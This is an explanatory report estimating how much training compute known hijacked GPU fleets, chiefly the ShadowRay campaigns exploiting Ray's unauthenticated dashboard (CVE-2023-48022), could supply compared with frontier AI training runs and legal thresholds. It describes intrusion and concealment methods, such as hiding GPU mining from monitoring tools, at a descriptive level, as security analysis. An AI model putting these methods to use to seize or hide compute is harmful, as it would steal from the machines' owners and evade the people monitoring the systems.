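# How the largest documented hijacked GPU fleets compare with the compute needed to train frontier AI models

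## What is a hijacked GPU fleet, and how is its computing power measured?

A hijacked GPU fleet is a group of machines with graphics processing units (GPUs) that one intruder, or the group behind one campaign of intrusions, controls at the same time without the owners' consent. Most of the machines are servers, either in a company's own data centre or rented from a cloud provider such as Amazon. Intruders have used them mainly to mine cryptocurrency, a practice called cryptojacking.

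AI developers train their models on the same kinds of chip, so an intruder with enough of them could in principle train a model too. How close any known fleet came to that can be calculated in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a model's training compute is the total FLOP spent on training it. A frontier training run, one of the largest of its time, takes at least 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known run, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

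### Why miners and AI developers want the same chips

A computer's central processing unit (CPU) has a modest number of powerful cores that switch quickly between tasks, while a GPU has thousands of simpler cores that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. NVIDIA (2022) lists 10,752 general-purpose cores in its RTX A6000 workstation card, along with 336 tensor cores, which are circuits that only do matrix arithmetic. Matrix arithmetic is the central operation in training and running neural networks, according to NVIDIA's description of the chip's design.

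Mining also suits GPUs, because it consists of many independent guesses, which thousands of cores can make at once. Computers on a currency's network compete to find a number that passes a mathematical test, which they can only do by guessing, and the network pays new coins to whoever finds one. Most miners join a pool, which divides the winnings according to how many guesses each member contributed and pays each share into the member's wallet.

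A cryptojacker installs mining software on a stranger's server and sets it to send the coins to their own wallet, while the owner pays for the electricity or cloud rental. *Probing the Activities of Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency-Mining Groups*, a report by the security firm Trend Micro, describes a test of XMRig, a common mining program, on one of the firm's own systems. Average CPU use rose from 13% to 100%. Trend Micro estimates that this increase would raise the electricity cost of a single cloud machine from $20 to $130 a month.

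Investigators can sometimes track operators through their mining income. Elastic Security Labs' *Fake Installers to Monero* tracks one operator, active since at least late 2023, partly through payouts in Monero, a currency popular with cryptojackers. Payouts give a rough estimate of how much mining the machines did, but are little help in identifying the chips.

Much illicit mining doesn't use GPUs. The mining program XMRig mines Monero mainly on the CPU, which Monero's algorithm favours. Trend Micro found that most legitimate miners prefer GPUs because they earn more, but that CPU mining becomes profitable for an intruder who has taken over many cloud machines. A campaign that infected ten thousand servers may therefore have had no GPUs, and a mining infection is not evidence that a server has one.

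The choice of mining program is a better clue to whether hijacked machines have GPUs. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) describes an attack on servers running ComfyUI, a program for generating images with AI. The intruders installed XMRig to mine Monero and lolMiner to mine another currency, Conflux. lolMiner runs on GPUs, so the intruders evidently expected to find some, but its presence doesn't show how many they found.

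### Exposed, compromised and controlled machines

Reports of an attack often give a single large number of servers, which may not be the size of the fleet. A machine is exposed if anyone can reach it from the internet, compromised if an intruder has broken into it, and controlled if it is running the intruder's work.

Suppose a scan finds 1,000 exposed servers with the same vulnerable program, and an intruder breaks into 200 of them. Some owners notice and clean up, a few mining programs crash, and on a given day 120 servers are mining. Thirty of those have two GPUs each, so the hijacked fleet has 120 servers and 60 GPUs. An estimate that counted all 1,000 servers in the scan and assumed eight GPUs in each, a common arrangement in AI data centres, would be 8,000 GPUs.

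A count of exposed addresses may also be too low. Large users group their machines, called nodes, into clusters that are each managed as one system, and one exposed address can give access to hundreds of nodes.

Different groups can also control the same machine at different times. Trend Micro recorded two mining groups, Kinsing and 8220, repeatedly taking the same cloud machine from each other within a day, so adding up the two groups' infections would count that machine twice. Hijackers also may not use a machine's full capacity. In the second ShadowRay campaign, the miners typically limited themselves to about 60% of the available CPU and GPU capacity, according to eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters*.

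Owners may not notice the mining. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes a miner that comes with an altered copy of the software library that monitoring tools use to read a GPU's activity. An administrator who relied on those readings could miss the mining.

### From GPUs to FLOP

Epoch AI has two main ways of estimating the training compute of a model whose developer has not published it. One is to count the operations from the model's design and the amount of training data. Epoch AI prefers it where the details are available, but a mining fleet has no model to count from. The other starts from the hardware, and it works for any group of GPUs:

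FLOP = number of GPUs × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues gave essentially the same formula in an earlier guide to estimating training compute. Mining is a different kind of work from training, so for a hijacked fleet the formula gives how much computation the GPUs could have done if the intruder had switched them to training a model.

The number of GPUs should be the number under the intruder's control, for the reasons above, and the number of seconds is how long the intruder held them. If machines joined or left the fleet during the campaign, each GPU's time should be added up separately, because multiplying the peak number of GPUs by the length of the whole campaign overstates the total.

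Peak FLOP/s is the most operations per second that a chip can perform. It depends on the number format, which is how many binary digits the chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process. For the A100, a data-centre chip, NVIDIA (2021) lists 19.5 trillion FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 312 trillion in 16-bit on the tensor cores, which is 16 times as fast. The newer H100 also supports an 8-bit format, which has twice the throughput of 16-bit, according to NVIDIA. Epoch AI does not adjust its FLOP counts for format, so the same chip running for the same hour can produce quite different totals depending on the format used. Sixteen-bit figures are the most useful common basis because all the chips that recur in the record support them.

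The speeds on NVIDIA's data sheets can also mislead. Its chips can skip some of the arithmetic when a model has zeros in the right places, a feature called sparsity, and this doubles the advertised speed. NVIDIA notes that sparsity helps more readily with running a finished model than with training one. The speed without the doubling is called the dense figure.

The A100 is twice as fast as the A6000 when both are measured the same way, but NVIDIA's headline figures for them are almost equal (312 trillion and 309.7 trillion FLOP/s) because only the A6000 figure includes sparsity. The 1,979 trillion FLOP/s that NVIDIA advertises for the H100 also includes sparsity, and the speed without it is half that, according to a footnote in NVIDIA's data sheet.

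| Chip | Peak, dense 16-bit (trillion FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents | FLOP in one hour at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 154.8 | 0.16 | 2.2 × 10^17 |
| A100 | 312 | 0.32 | 4.5 × 10^17 |
| H100 (SXM version) | 989 | 1 | 1.4 × 10^18 |

H100-equivalents measure hardware by the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed in the same number format. The SXM version is the fastest H100 on NVIDIA's lists. The version that plugs into an ordinary server slot reaches about 756 trillion operations per second, so a chip's speed can be uncertain even when a report identifies it as an H100.

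Utilisation is the share of its chips' peak speed that a training job achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its database, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. Developers seldom publish the figure, and Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models in one analysis of the growth in training compute. A middle value of 40% is reasonable, though probably too high for machines scattered among many owners.

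Take 100 A100s held for 30 days, which is 2,592,000 seconds:

100 × (312 × 10^12) × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP

At 30% utilisation, the hypothetical fleet could perform 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP in a month, and at 50% it could perform 4.0 × 10^22. Both totals are far below a frontier run, and it would take about 300 such fleets to reach 10^25 FLOP. But they exceed what some well-known older models needed. Epoch AI applies the same formula to iGPT-L, a version of the 2020 image model ImageGPT, which trained for roughly 2,500 days of chip time on the V100, the A100's predecessor. At 125 trillion FLOP/s and 30% utilisation, its training took 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP, about a quarter of what the hypothetical fleet could do in a month.

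### From a rental bill to GPU-hours

Some accounts of an intrusion give the victim's cloud bill and no list of hardware. A bill can still yield an estimate in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour:

GPU-hours = bill ÷ price of one GPU-hour

Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives median prices for November 2026 of $1.94 an hour for an A100 and $3.92 for an H100. At those prices, a $100,000 bill would buy about 51,500 hours on A100s or 25,500 on H100s. The bill doesn't show the size of the fleet, because 72 A100s running for a month and more than 2,100 running for a day would both use about 51,500 GPU-hours and perform the same total FLOP.

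Not knowing which chip the machines had adds only modest uncertainty to the estimate, because faster chips cost more. At 40% utilisation, the $100,000 corresponds to 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP if the machines had A100s and 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP if they had H100s.

The assumed price can change the estimate more, partly because prices vary over time. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the price of an H100 at $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 and $2.80 in March 2026, so a $100,000 bill would represent about 15,100 GPU-hours at the first price and 35,700 at the second. List prices can also drop suddenly. AWS's *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025) records that in June 2025 Amazon cut the on-demand price of its H100 machines by up to 45% and of its A100 machines by up to 33%.

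The choice of provider matters even more. In early November 2026, Sarı found the H200, a close relative of the H100, renting for between $2.09 an hour at a small provider and $13.78 at Microsoft Azure. At those two prices, our $100,000 covers 47,800 or 7,300 GPU-hours. Spot machines, which the provider can take back at any time, cost about 46% less than the standard rate for chips of the A100 and H100 generations, so the same bill represents nearly twice as many hours if the machines were spot.

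The best price to use is therefore the one the victim's provider charged on the date of the attack. A market average is a weak substitute. This calculation works only if the money was spent on GPUs. A cloud bill may also cover storage, network traffic and CPU-only machines, and if the intruder was mining Monero on CPUs, the correct number of GPU-hours may be zero.

### Grades of evidence

GPU counts for hijacked fleets are rarely public, so the evidence behind figures for these fleets varies considerably. The figures fall into three grades according to that evidence.

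An observed figure is one reported directly by somebody with access to the machines, such as an investigator who logged in and listed the GPUs. An inferred figure is calculated from other reported facts, for example by dividing a bill by the price per GPU-hour to get GPU-hours. A ceiling is the highest figure consistent with the reported facts. In the invented example above, the 8,000 GPUs that someone might calculate from the scan are at best a ceiling, and only if no server had more than eight GPUs and no address led to a larger cluster.

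A compute total is only as reliable as its least reliable input. If an investigator counted the GPUs but nobody knows how long the intruder controlled them, multiplying by the longest possible period gives only an upper bound, even if the count is accurate. Every FLOP total for a mining fleet is at best an estimate, because it depends on an assumed utilisation.

The grade shows where a figure came from, but not how far off it might be. A useful comparison is the confidence bands Epoch AI gives its own estimates, each intended to contain the true value nine times out of ten. Epoch AI allows a factor of 3 in either direction when the hardware and training time are known and only utilisation is a guess. The factor rises to 10 when more is ambiguous, such as the number format, and to 31 when the hardware and training time are largely guesswork. Many inferred figures for hijacked fleets belong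 in the wider bands, since the chip type, chip count and duration may all be uncertain at once. A ceiling has no such band, because the true figure could be anywhere below it.

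## How much compute does a frontier training run take?

Public estimates put frontier training runs between 10^25 and about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Most of these figures come from outsiders, because AI developers usually keep their training compute secret from competitors. Epoch AI keeps a list of models at or above 10^25 FLOP, which had 33 entries in mid-2025. Another 22 models may have belonged on it, but the evidence was too thin to tell. Six of the entries show how much the estimates vary in size and quality:

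| Model | Developer | Estimated FLOP | Basis of the estimate | Epoch AI's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 | Inflection AI | 1.0 × 10^25 | Figure published by the developer | High precision |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | Hardware and training time | Low precision |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and data | High precision |
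| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with related models | Speculative |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | Training time, hardware and company statements | High precision |

### How outsiders estimate training compute

The most direct method needs only the size of the model and the amount of training data. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its data comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more. The total is therefore about 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

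training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for those only the active parameters count.

This formula covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, but not later stages such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The omission hardly mattered when the European Union drafted its AI Act, because pretraining then accounted for 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on the later stages, so counting only pretraining may noticeably underestimate the total compute.

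For GPT-4, Epoch AI started from the hardware and training time instead, using the same kind of calculation as for a hijacked fleet. About 21,600 A100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation would reach its estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI worked from the training cost and the rental price at a GPU provider. Anthropic's comments suggested only that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, so Epoch AI could only conclude that the run took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

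When a developer has published none of these details, Epoch AI may estimate training compute from the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score for models whose training compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the new model's score. The final estimate is the median across all the benchmarks. Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute one at a time and estimating each one's compute from its scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest error among the published examples was for DeepSeek-V2, which took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train but was estimated at 4.6 × 10^24.

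Estimating training compute from scores assumes that the model's developer got about as much ability from each FLOP as the developers of the models on the curve. If the developer used more efficient methods, the estimate will be too high. For this reason, Epoch AI did not estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's training compute from its scores.

Better reinforcement learning can cause the same error. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training. But they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. An outsider who saw only those scores might well have concluded that Anthropic had pretrained a bigger model each time.

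### The largest known run

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run. It estimates that training Grok 4 took only slightly more compute than Grok 3, and about 24 times as much as GPT-4.

Companies may well have done larger training runs that they haven't disclosed. Epoch AI calculates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the record had grown at that rate since xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it would now be close to 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Either growth has slowed or developers have not disclosed their largest runs.

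The hardware for a run of that size exists. The largest AI data centre on Epoch AI's list, Amazon and Anthropic's site in New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, it could reach 10^25 FLOP in ten hours, match Grok 4's training compute in three weeks, and reach 5 × 10^27 FLOP in about seven months.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of capability. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said the same day that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Claude models need and that some took well under 10^26 FLOP, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*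 (2026).

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the LessWrong web forum, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later stages as well as pretraining.

Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in backslashN's discussion, says Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too. Anthropic has postponed pretraining of a larger model to January 2027, and he guesses it will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, three times as much as Grok 4.

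Nesov also doesn't know which number format Anthropic's figure refers to. On H100s, 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic would take half as long as in 16-bit.

The disclosure casts doubt on some outside estimates more than others. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially pretrained its Opus 4 series with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, and he has now worked through what a quarter of that figure would imply. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 also looks high. Anthropic released that model in 2025, so the disclosure doesn't cover it, but a company with growing compute would be unlikely to use less on most of its later models. Epoch AI had called the estimate speculative and thought anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 was plausible. The estimates for Grok don't depend on benchmark scores or on anything Anthropic does, so the disclosure gives no reason to lower them.

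Hijacked fleets should be compared with smaller training runs as well as Grok 4's, which took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, because Anthropic has trained leading models with less than a fifth of that compute. The exact amounts are unclear, but according to IT之家, McCandlish expects that lowering a regulatory threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would bring more Claude models under regulation. That implies at least some Claude models took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP to train.

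However, an intruder with 10^26 FLOP could not expect to train a model as good as Claude. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. Anyone without Anthropic's methods and data would probably need more compute for the same result.

Three yardsticks are therefore useful for the largest runs. The first is 10^25 FLOP, which is the bottom of the frontier range and about half the compute used to train GPT-4. The second is 10^26 FLOP, an upper limit for most of the 2026 Claude models. The third is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the compute used to train Grok 4.

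### Legal thresholds on the same scale

Several laws use compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a developer has extra duties. The European Commission's guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, which brings basic duties such as documentation. Stricter EU rules apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that includes those above 10^25 FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*).

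California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their training-compute thresholds at 10^26 FLOP. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, the high thresholds common in American bills follow a Biden executive order that is no longer in force.

Most Claude models released in 2026 fall below the American threshold. IT之家 reports that Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25.

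The European figure of 10^23 FLOP is the most interesting of these for hijacked fleets. It is one hundredth of the low end of the frontier range, but still enough to train a model that the Commission would regard as general-purpose.

### How many GPUs each yardstick requires

At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, or 3,250 H100s running for 90 days. Finishing the same run in 90 days on A100s would take 10,300 GPUs.

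| Training compute (FLOP) | H100-hours | H100s needed for 90 days | A100-hours | A100s needed for 90 days | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 70,000 | 33 | 223,000 | 103 | 3 days |
| 10^25 | 7.0 million | 3,250 | 22.3 million | 10,300 | 293 days |
| 10^26 | 70 million | 32,500 | 223 million | 103,000 | 8 years |
| 5 × 10^26 | 351 million | 163,000 | 1.1 billion | 515,000 | 40 years |

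The figures in the table assume dense 16-bit arithmetic and machines that run without interruption. They also assume that the GPUs can exchange data quickly enough to train one model together, which is normal in a data centre but much harder for machines scattered across the internet.

Utilisation makes a moderate difference to the number of GPUs needed. A run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days would take 4,330 H100s at 30% utilisation and 2,600 at 50%. Even professional developers can fall below 30%. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips. At 15%, the run would take about 8,700 GPUs.

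A smaller fleet could compensate by running for longer, but only up to a point. Across 38 large language models, Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs has grown by about 40% a year since 2020. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because chips and algorithms improve so quickly that developers would do better to wait and start with newer ones. A nine-month run would still need about 1,080 H100s to reach 10^25 FLOP, and about 10,800 to reach 10^26.

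An intruder who doesn't pay for the hardware has less reason to worry about chip prices, but a long training run would still leave them with an outdated model. They would also have to keep control of the machines throughout the run.

At Sarı's median price of $3.92 per H100-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $28 million, a run of 10^26 FLOP $275 million, and a run the size of Grok 4's nearly $1.4 billion. If the intruder used hijacked cloud accounts, the account owners would together receive bills of roughly this size. The 10^25 FLOP run would cost more on A100s, about $43 million, because the older chip's lower price doesn't fully make up for its lower speed.

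### What developers spend before the final run

The figures so far cover only the run that produces the finished model. Before it, developers pay for experiments, for generating artificial training data and for models that they never release. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with total spending on computing for research and development (R&D) at three companies:

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Total spending per dollar of final runs |
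|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

The OpenAI figures are for 2024. Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, published their R&D spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Their figures cover the 12 months ending in mid-2025 and September 2025, respectively. For both, Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs by converting each model's FLOP into GPU-hours and multiplying by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour.

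The share for MiniMax is the least certain because it depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be about 12%, but that figure is somewhat too low because the R&D total still includes what MiniMax spent developing them.

These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP would probably differ. Experiments tend to leave GPUs idle more often than final runs do, so a dollar spent on them buys fewer operations. Shares of GPU-hours should be closer to the shares of spending. If a developer's final runs took 10^25 FLOP, or 7 million H100-hours, and made up 9.6% to 22.6% of its R&D compute, the whole programme would take 31 million to 73 million H100-hours, enough to keep 3,500 to 8,300 H100s busy for a year.

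An intruder who copied a published method could skip many of the experiments. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to do the same, and so to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax does spend a larger share. It also had help from a competitor's model, since Anthropic has reported that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. But Z.ai is also behind the frontier and its share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. The figures for a single run are therefore a minimum, which assumes that the intruder knows exactly what to do and makes no mistakes.

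## How many GPUs did the ShadowRay campaigns control?

Oligo Security, the Israeli firm that discovered the two ShadowRay hacking campaigns, has not published a GPU total for either. The campaigns, one in 2023–24 and one in 2025, targeted clusters that companies and universities were using for AI. Both exploited the same weakness in Ray, a program that spreads computing work across a cluster.

The cluster counts, prices and dates in Oligo's reports suggest that the first campaign reached at least a few hundred GPUs and perhaps as many as 9,300, though the higher figure depends on a valuation that Oligo did not explain. For the second campaign, only one cluster has enough published detail for an estimate, and most of its machines probably had no GPU.

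### How intruders take over a Ray cluster

Ray is free, open-source software that splits a program into parts and runs them on whichever machines in a cluster have spare CPUs or GPUs. AI developers use it to train and run models that are too big for a single machine. Anyscale, the company that maintains the software, names Uber, Amazon and OpenAI as Ray users, according to *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, Oligo Security's report on the first ShadowRay campaign.

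Each Ray cluster has a web dashboard that accepts jobs without checking who submits them, so anyone who can reach the dashboard can run commands on the cluster. Anyscale designed Ray this way. It tells users in its documentation to run Ray only inside a protected network, and it considers access control the users' responsibility. When security researchers reported five flaws in Ray in late 2023, Anyscale fixed four and disputed this one, catalogued as CVE-2023-48022. Many security scanners ignore disputed flaws, so users often had no warning.

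Many users left their dashboards open to the internet. Oligo found that popular installation templates could expose them by default, and that the industry experts it spoke to did not know the dashboard could accept jobs.

An intruder who finds an open dashboard can have Ray run a job on every node, including nodes with no internet address of their own, without breaking into each machine separately.

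Ray also keeps an inventory of each cluster's CPUs and GPUs, which any job can request. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), Oligo's report on the second campaign, describes how the intruders' software used this inventory in 2025 to decide how much of a cluster to take. Oligo's researchers could see the dashboards and job histories of some compromised clusters, so they may well have seen those clusters' exact GPU counts.

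### The first campaign, 2023–24

Oligo made the first campaign public in March 2024. It had found hundreds of compromised clusters, whose owners included medical companies, video analytics companies and universities. Most of the clusters already contained mining software or a hidden connection that gave the intruder remote control. Oligo said each cluster had many nodes, most of them with GPUs.

The only GPU model Oligo names is the A6000, which is about a sixth as fast as an H100. Oligo's researchers saw A6000s in one compromised machine. They also say that most of the GPU models they found were out of stock at the time, which suggests the chips were in demand but doesn't show how many there were.

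Oligo's report also mentions thousands of compromised servers, which is compatible with hundreds of clusters if a typical cluster had several servers. SecurityWeek also reported hundreds of hacked clusters, but VentureBeat wrote that attackers had been able to exploit the AI workloads of "thousands of companies". Oligo had made the much weaker claim that thousands of companies and servers were exposed to the attack.

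"Hundreds" of clusters means at least 200. If each had only three nodes, two of them with one GPU each, the total would be 400 GPUs, which is a rough minimum. The true number was probably higher, because "many nodes" suggests more than three and AI servers often have several GPUs each. But this estimate covers everything Oligo found over several weeks, so one group could have controlled fewer GPUs on any given day.

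The length of the intrusions is also uncertain. Oligo says that some machines were compromised for at least seven months, but the evidence it describes is indirect. The first miner its researchers noticed dated from 21 February 2024. Using public internet-monitoring tools, they found that a linked IP address had been accepting connections since 5 September 2023, about two months before the flaw became public, according to SecurityWeek. This shows that a server was running, but the intruders may have set it up long before they hijacked any GPUs.

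The end of March is 208 days, or slightly less than seven months, after 5 September, but only 39 days after the first miner. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024. The entry relies on one source, evidently Oligo's report, so it does not independently confirm the longer period.

### Testing the billion-dollar valuation

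Oligo's best-known figure for the first campaign is its estimate, based on clusters it had observed in the previous few weeks, that machines and computing power worth almost a billion dollars "might have been compromised". The Record's *Thousands of companies using Ray framework exposed to cyberattacks, researchers say* left out the "might" and gave the sum as the total value of what had been compromised.

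Just before the valuation, Oligo notes that renting a GPU machine from Amazon could cost as much as $858,480 a year. If the billion dollars is also a year's rent, and every machine cost that much and had eight GPUs, the fleet would be:

$1 billion ÷ $858,480 ≈ 1,160 machines

1,160 × 8 ≈ 9,300 GPUs

The machine's price works out to $98 an hour, or $12.25 per GPU. Oligo doesn't name the machine, but probably only the newest chips cost that much at the time, so the 9,300 GPUs would presumably be H100s.

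The intruders probably had much less hardware than this. Machines that "might have been compromised" could include some that were merely exposed. Some nodes had no GPUs, and the A6000s that Oligo saw are far slower than H100s. If all 9,300 GPUs had been A6000s, they would have had the computing power of only about 1,460 H100s.

Oligo also doesn't show that anyone controlled all of these machines at once. Its researchers were notifying owners and helping them clean up, so some clusters may have dropped out of the fleet while others joined. Oligo believed the same attackers were behind many of the infections because of similarities between them, but it doesn't say how many.

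One assumption, however, could make the estimate too low. The calculation divides a billion dollars a year by the highest machine price, which gives the smallest number of machines that could be worth that much. At $3 to $4 an hour, the price that Oligo later quoted for an A100, a billion dollars would rent 28,500 to 38,100 A100s for a year. Oligo also mentioned thousands of compromised servers, which suggests that the machines were cheaper and more numerous than the calculation assumes.

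Those A100s would have the computing power of 9,000 to 12,000 H100s, which is close to the original figure, so the comparison with AI training changes little.

A more serious problem is that Oligo doesn't explain what it priced. If the billion dollars was the cost of buying the hardware, dividing it by a year's rent gives the wrong count. The true count could be higher, since a year's rent at $98 an hour is probably more than the price of the machine.

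The 9,300 figure, if it means H100s, is therefore a reasonable upper estimate of the computing power the intruders may have held, but the published facts don't strictly rule out more.

### ShadowRay 2.0 and the 230,000 exposed servers

In early November 2025, Oligo noticed a new wave of attacks exploiting the same weakness. Lumelsky and Elbaz attribute it to new attackers, who used the name IronErn440, so the two campaigns' machines should not be counted as one fleet.

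The group stored its malware on GitLab, a code-sharing site, and hijacked machines checked for a new version every 15 minutes. GitLab removed the group's account on 5 November after Oligo reported it. By 10 November the group was using a similar site, GitHub, and when GitHub blocked it on 17 November, the group opened another account within two hours. Hijacked clusters also searched the internet for other exposed clusters, so the infection could spread with little work by the group.

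Oligo published its findings on 18 November, about two weeks after it first noticed the attacks. Lumelsky and Elbaz say the campaign may have been active since September 2024, about 14 months before publication. Few machines are likely to have stayed under one group's control throughout, because several groups were competing for the same clusters. IronErn440's software shut down rival miners and blocked their connections. Another group, TeamPCP, has also attacked Ray as part of a wider campaign against cloud systems.

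The widely reported figure of 230,000 is the number of Ray servers that Oligo found exposed to the internet. Lumelsky and Elbaz say that only "a portion" were confirmed as vulnerable or already compromised. Some were honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers.

The count of 230,000 also doesn't match a chart caption in the new report, which describes the growth in exposed servers as tenfold. Oligo had seen only a few thousand in its earlier research, so an increase to 230,000 would be far more than tenfold.

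The Hacker News (2025) gave 230,500 as the number of "publicly accessible" servers, not the number compromised. Hive Pro's *ShadowRay Strikes Back* conflated the two, describing a campaign to "compromise over 200,000 exposed Ray servers globally".

If every exposed server were a hijacked machine with eight GPUs, the fleet would have 1.84 million GPUs. That is more than twice the number of H100s needed to match Amazon and Anthropic's New Carlisle data centre. A fleet of this size is very unlikely to have escaped notice until November 2025.

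However, 1.84 million is not a strict upper limit, because one exposed address can lead to a large cluster. The number of clusters that ran the group's software would be more useful, but Oligo has not published it. A summary by the cloud security firm Wiz describes the group's methods in similar detail but gives no count of machines or GPUs.

### Evidence that the second campaign used GPUs

Lumelsky and Elbaz say the group looked for clusters with NVIDIA GPUs, especially A100s. They show a compromised A100 cluster but don't state its size in the text.

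The researchers' most specific evidence of hidden GPU mining is a machine with 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory in use while Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle. They conclude that a miner was using the GPUs without Ray tracking it. That may be right, but an AI model that the owner had loaded and left idle could produce the same readings. They also identify the miner as XMRig, which mainly uses CPUs.

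Other details suggest that the group cared at least as much about CPUs as about GPUs. Some of its software checked whether a machine had at least four CPUs, and the group later raised that minimum to eight. The code applied the label "VERY GOOD BOY" to machines with eight or more CPUs and full administrator access.

The evidence for GPU mining is stronger after the move to GitHub. The group then added software that checked a machine for an NVIDIA GPU and installed a suitable miner if it found one. Lumelsky and Elbaz list Rigel, a GPU mining program, among the files from this phase. The fleet therefore probably included working GPUs by mid-November 2025, but their number is unknown.

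### The cluster of a thousand nodes

The largest find in either report is a cluster of more than a thousand active nodes. Lumelsky and Elbaz use on-demand rental prices to value it at $4 million a year in one place and more than $3 million in another. Both values are too low for all the nodes to have been eight-GPU servers, which would have given the intruders 8,000 GPUs.

A year has 8,760 hours, so a thousand nodes at those prices would cost:

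$3 million ÷ (1,000 × 8,760) ≈ $0.34 per node-hour

$4 million ÷ (1,000 × 8,760) ≈ $0.46 per node-hour

This is the price of a small CPU-only machine. A node with a single A100 would cost $3 to $4 an hour at Oligo's prices, roughly seven to twelve times as much. If the cluster had well over a thousand nodes, the average price per node would be even lower.

Averages can hide a few expensive machines among many cheap ones, but even the owner's entire budget would have paid for only about 90 to 150 A100s, with nothing left for the other nodes. If the cluster had a thousand CPU machines at a very low $0.20 an hour each, they would cost $1.75 million a year, and the remaining money would rent 36 to 86 A100s.

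The calculation does not rule out older, weaker GPUs, some of which rent for little more than a CPU machine. The cluster therefore had at most about 150 A100s and may have had none.

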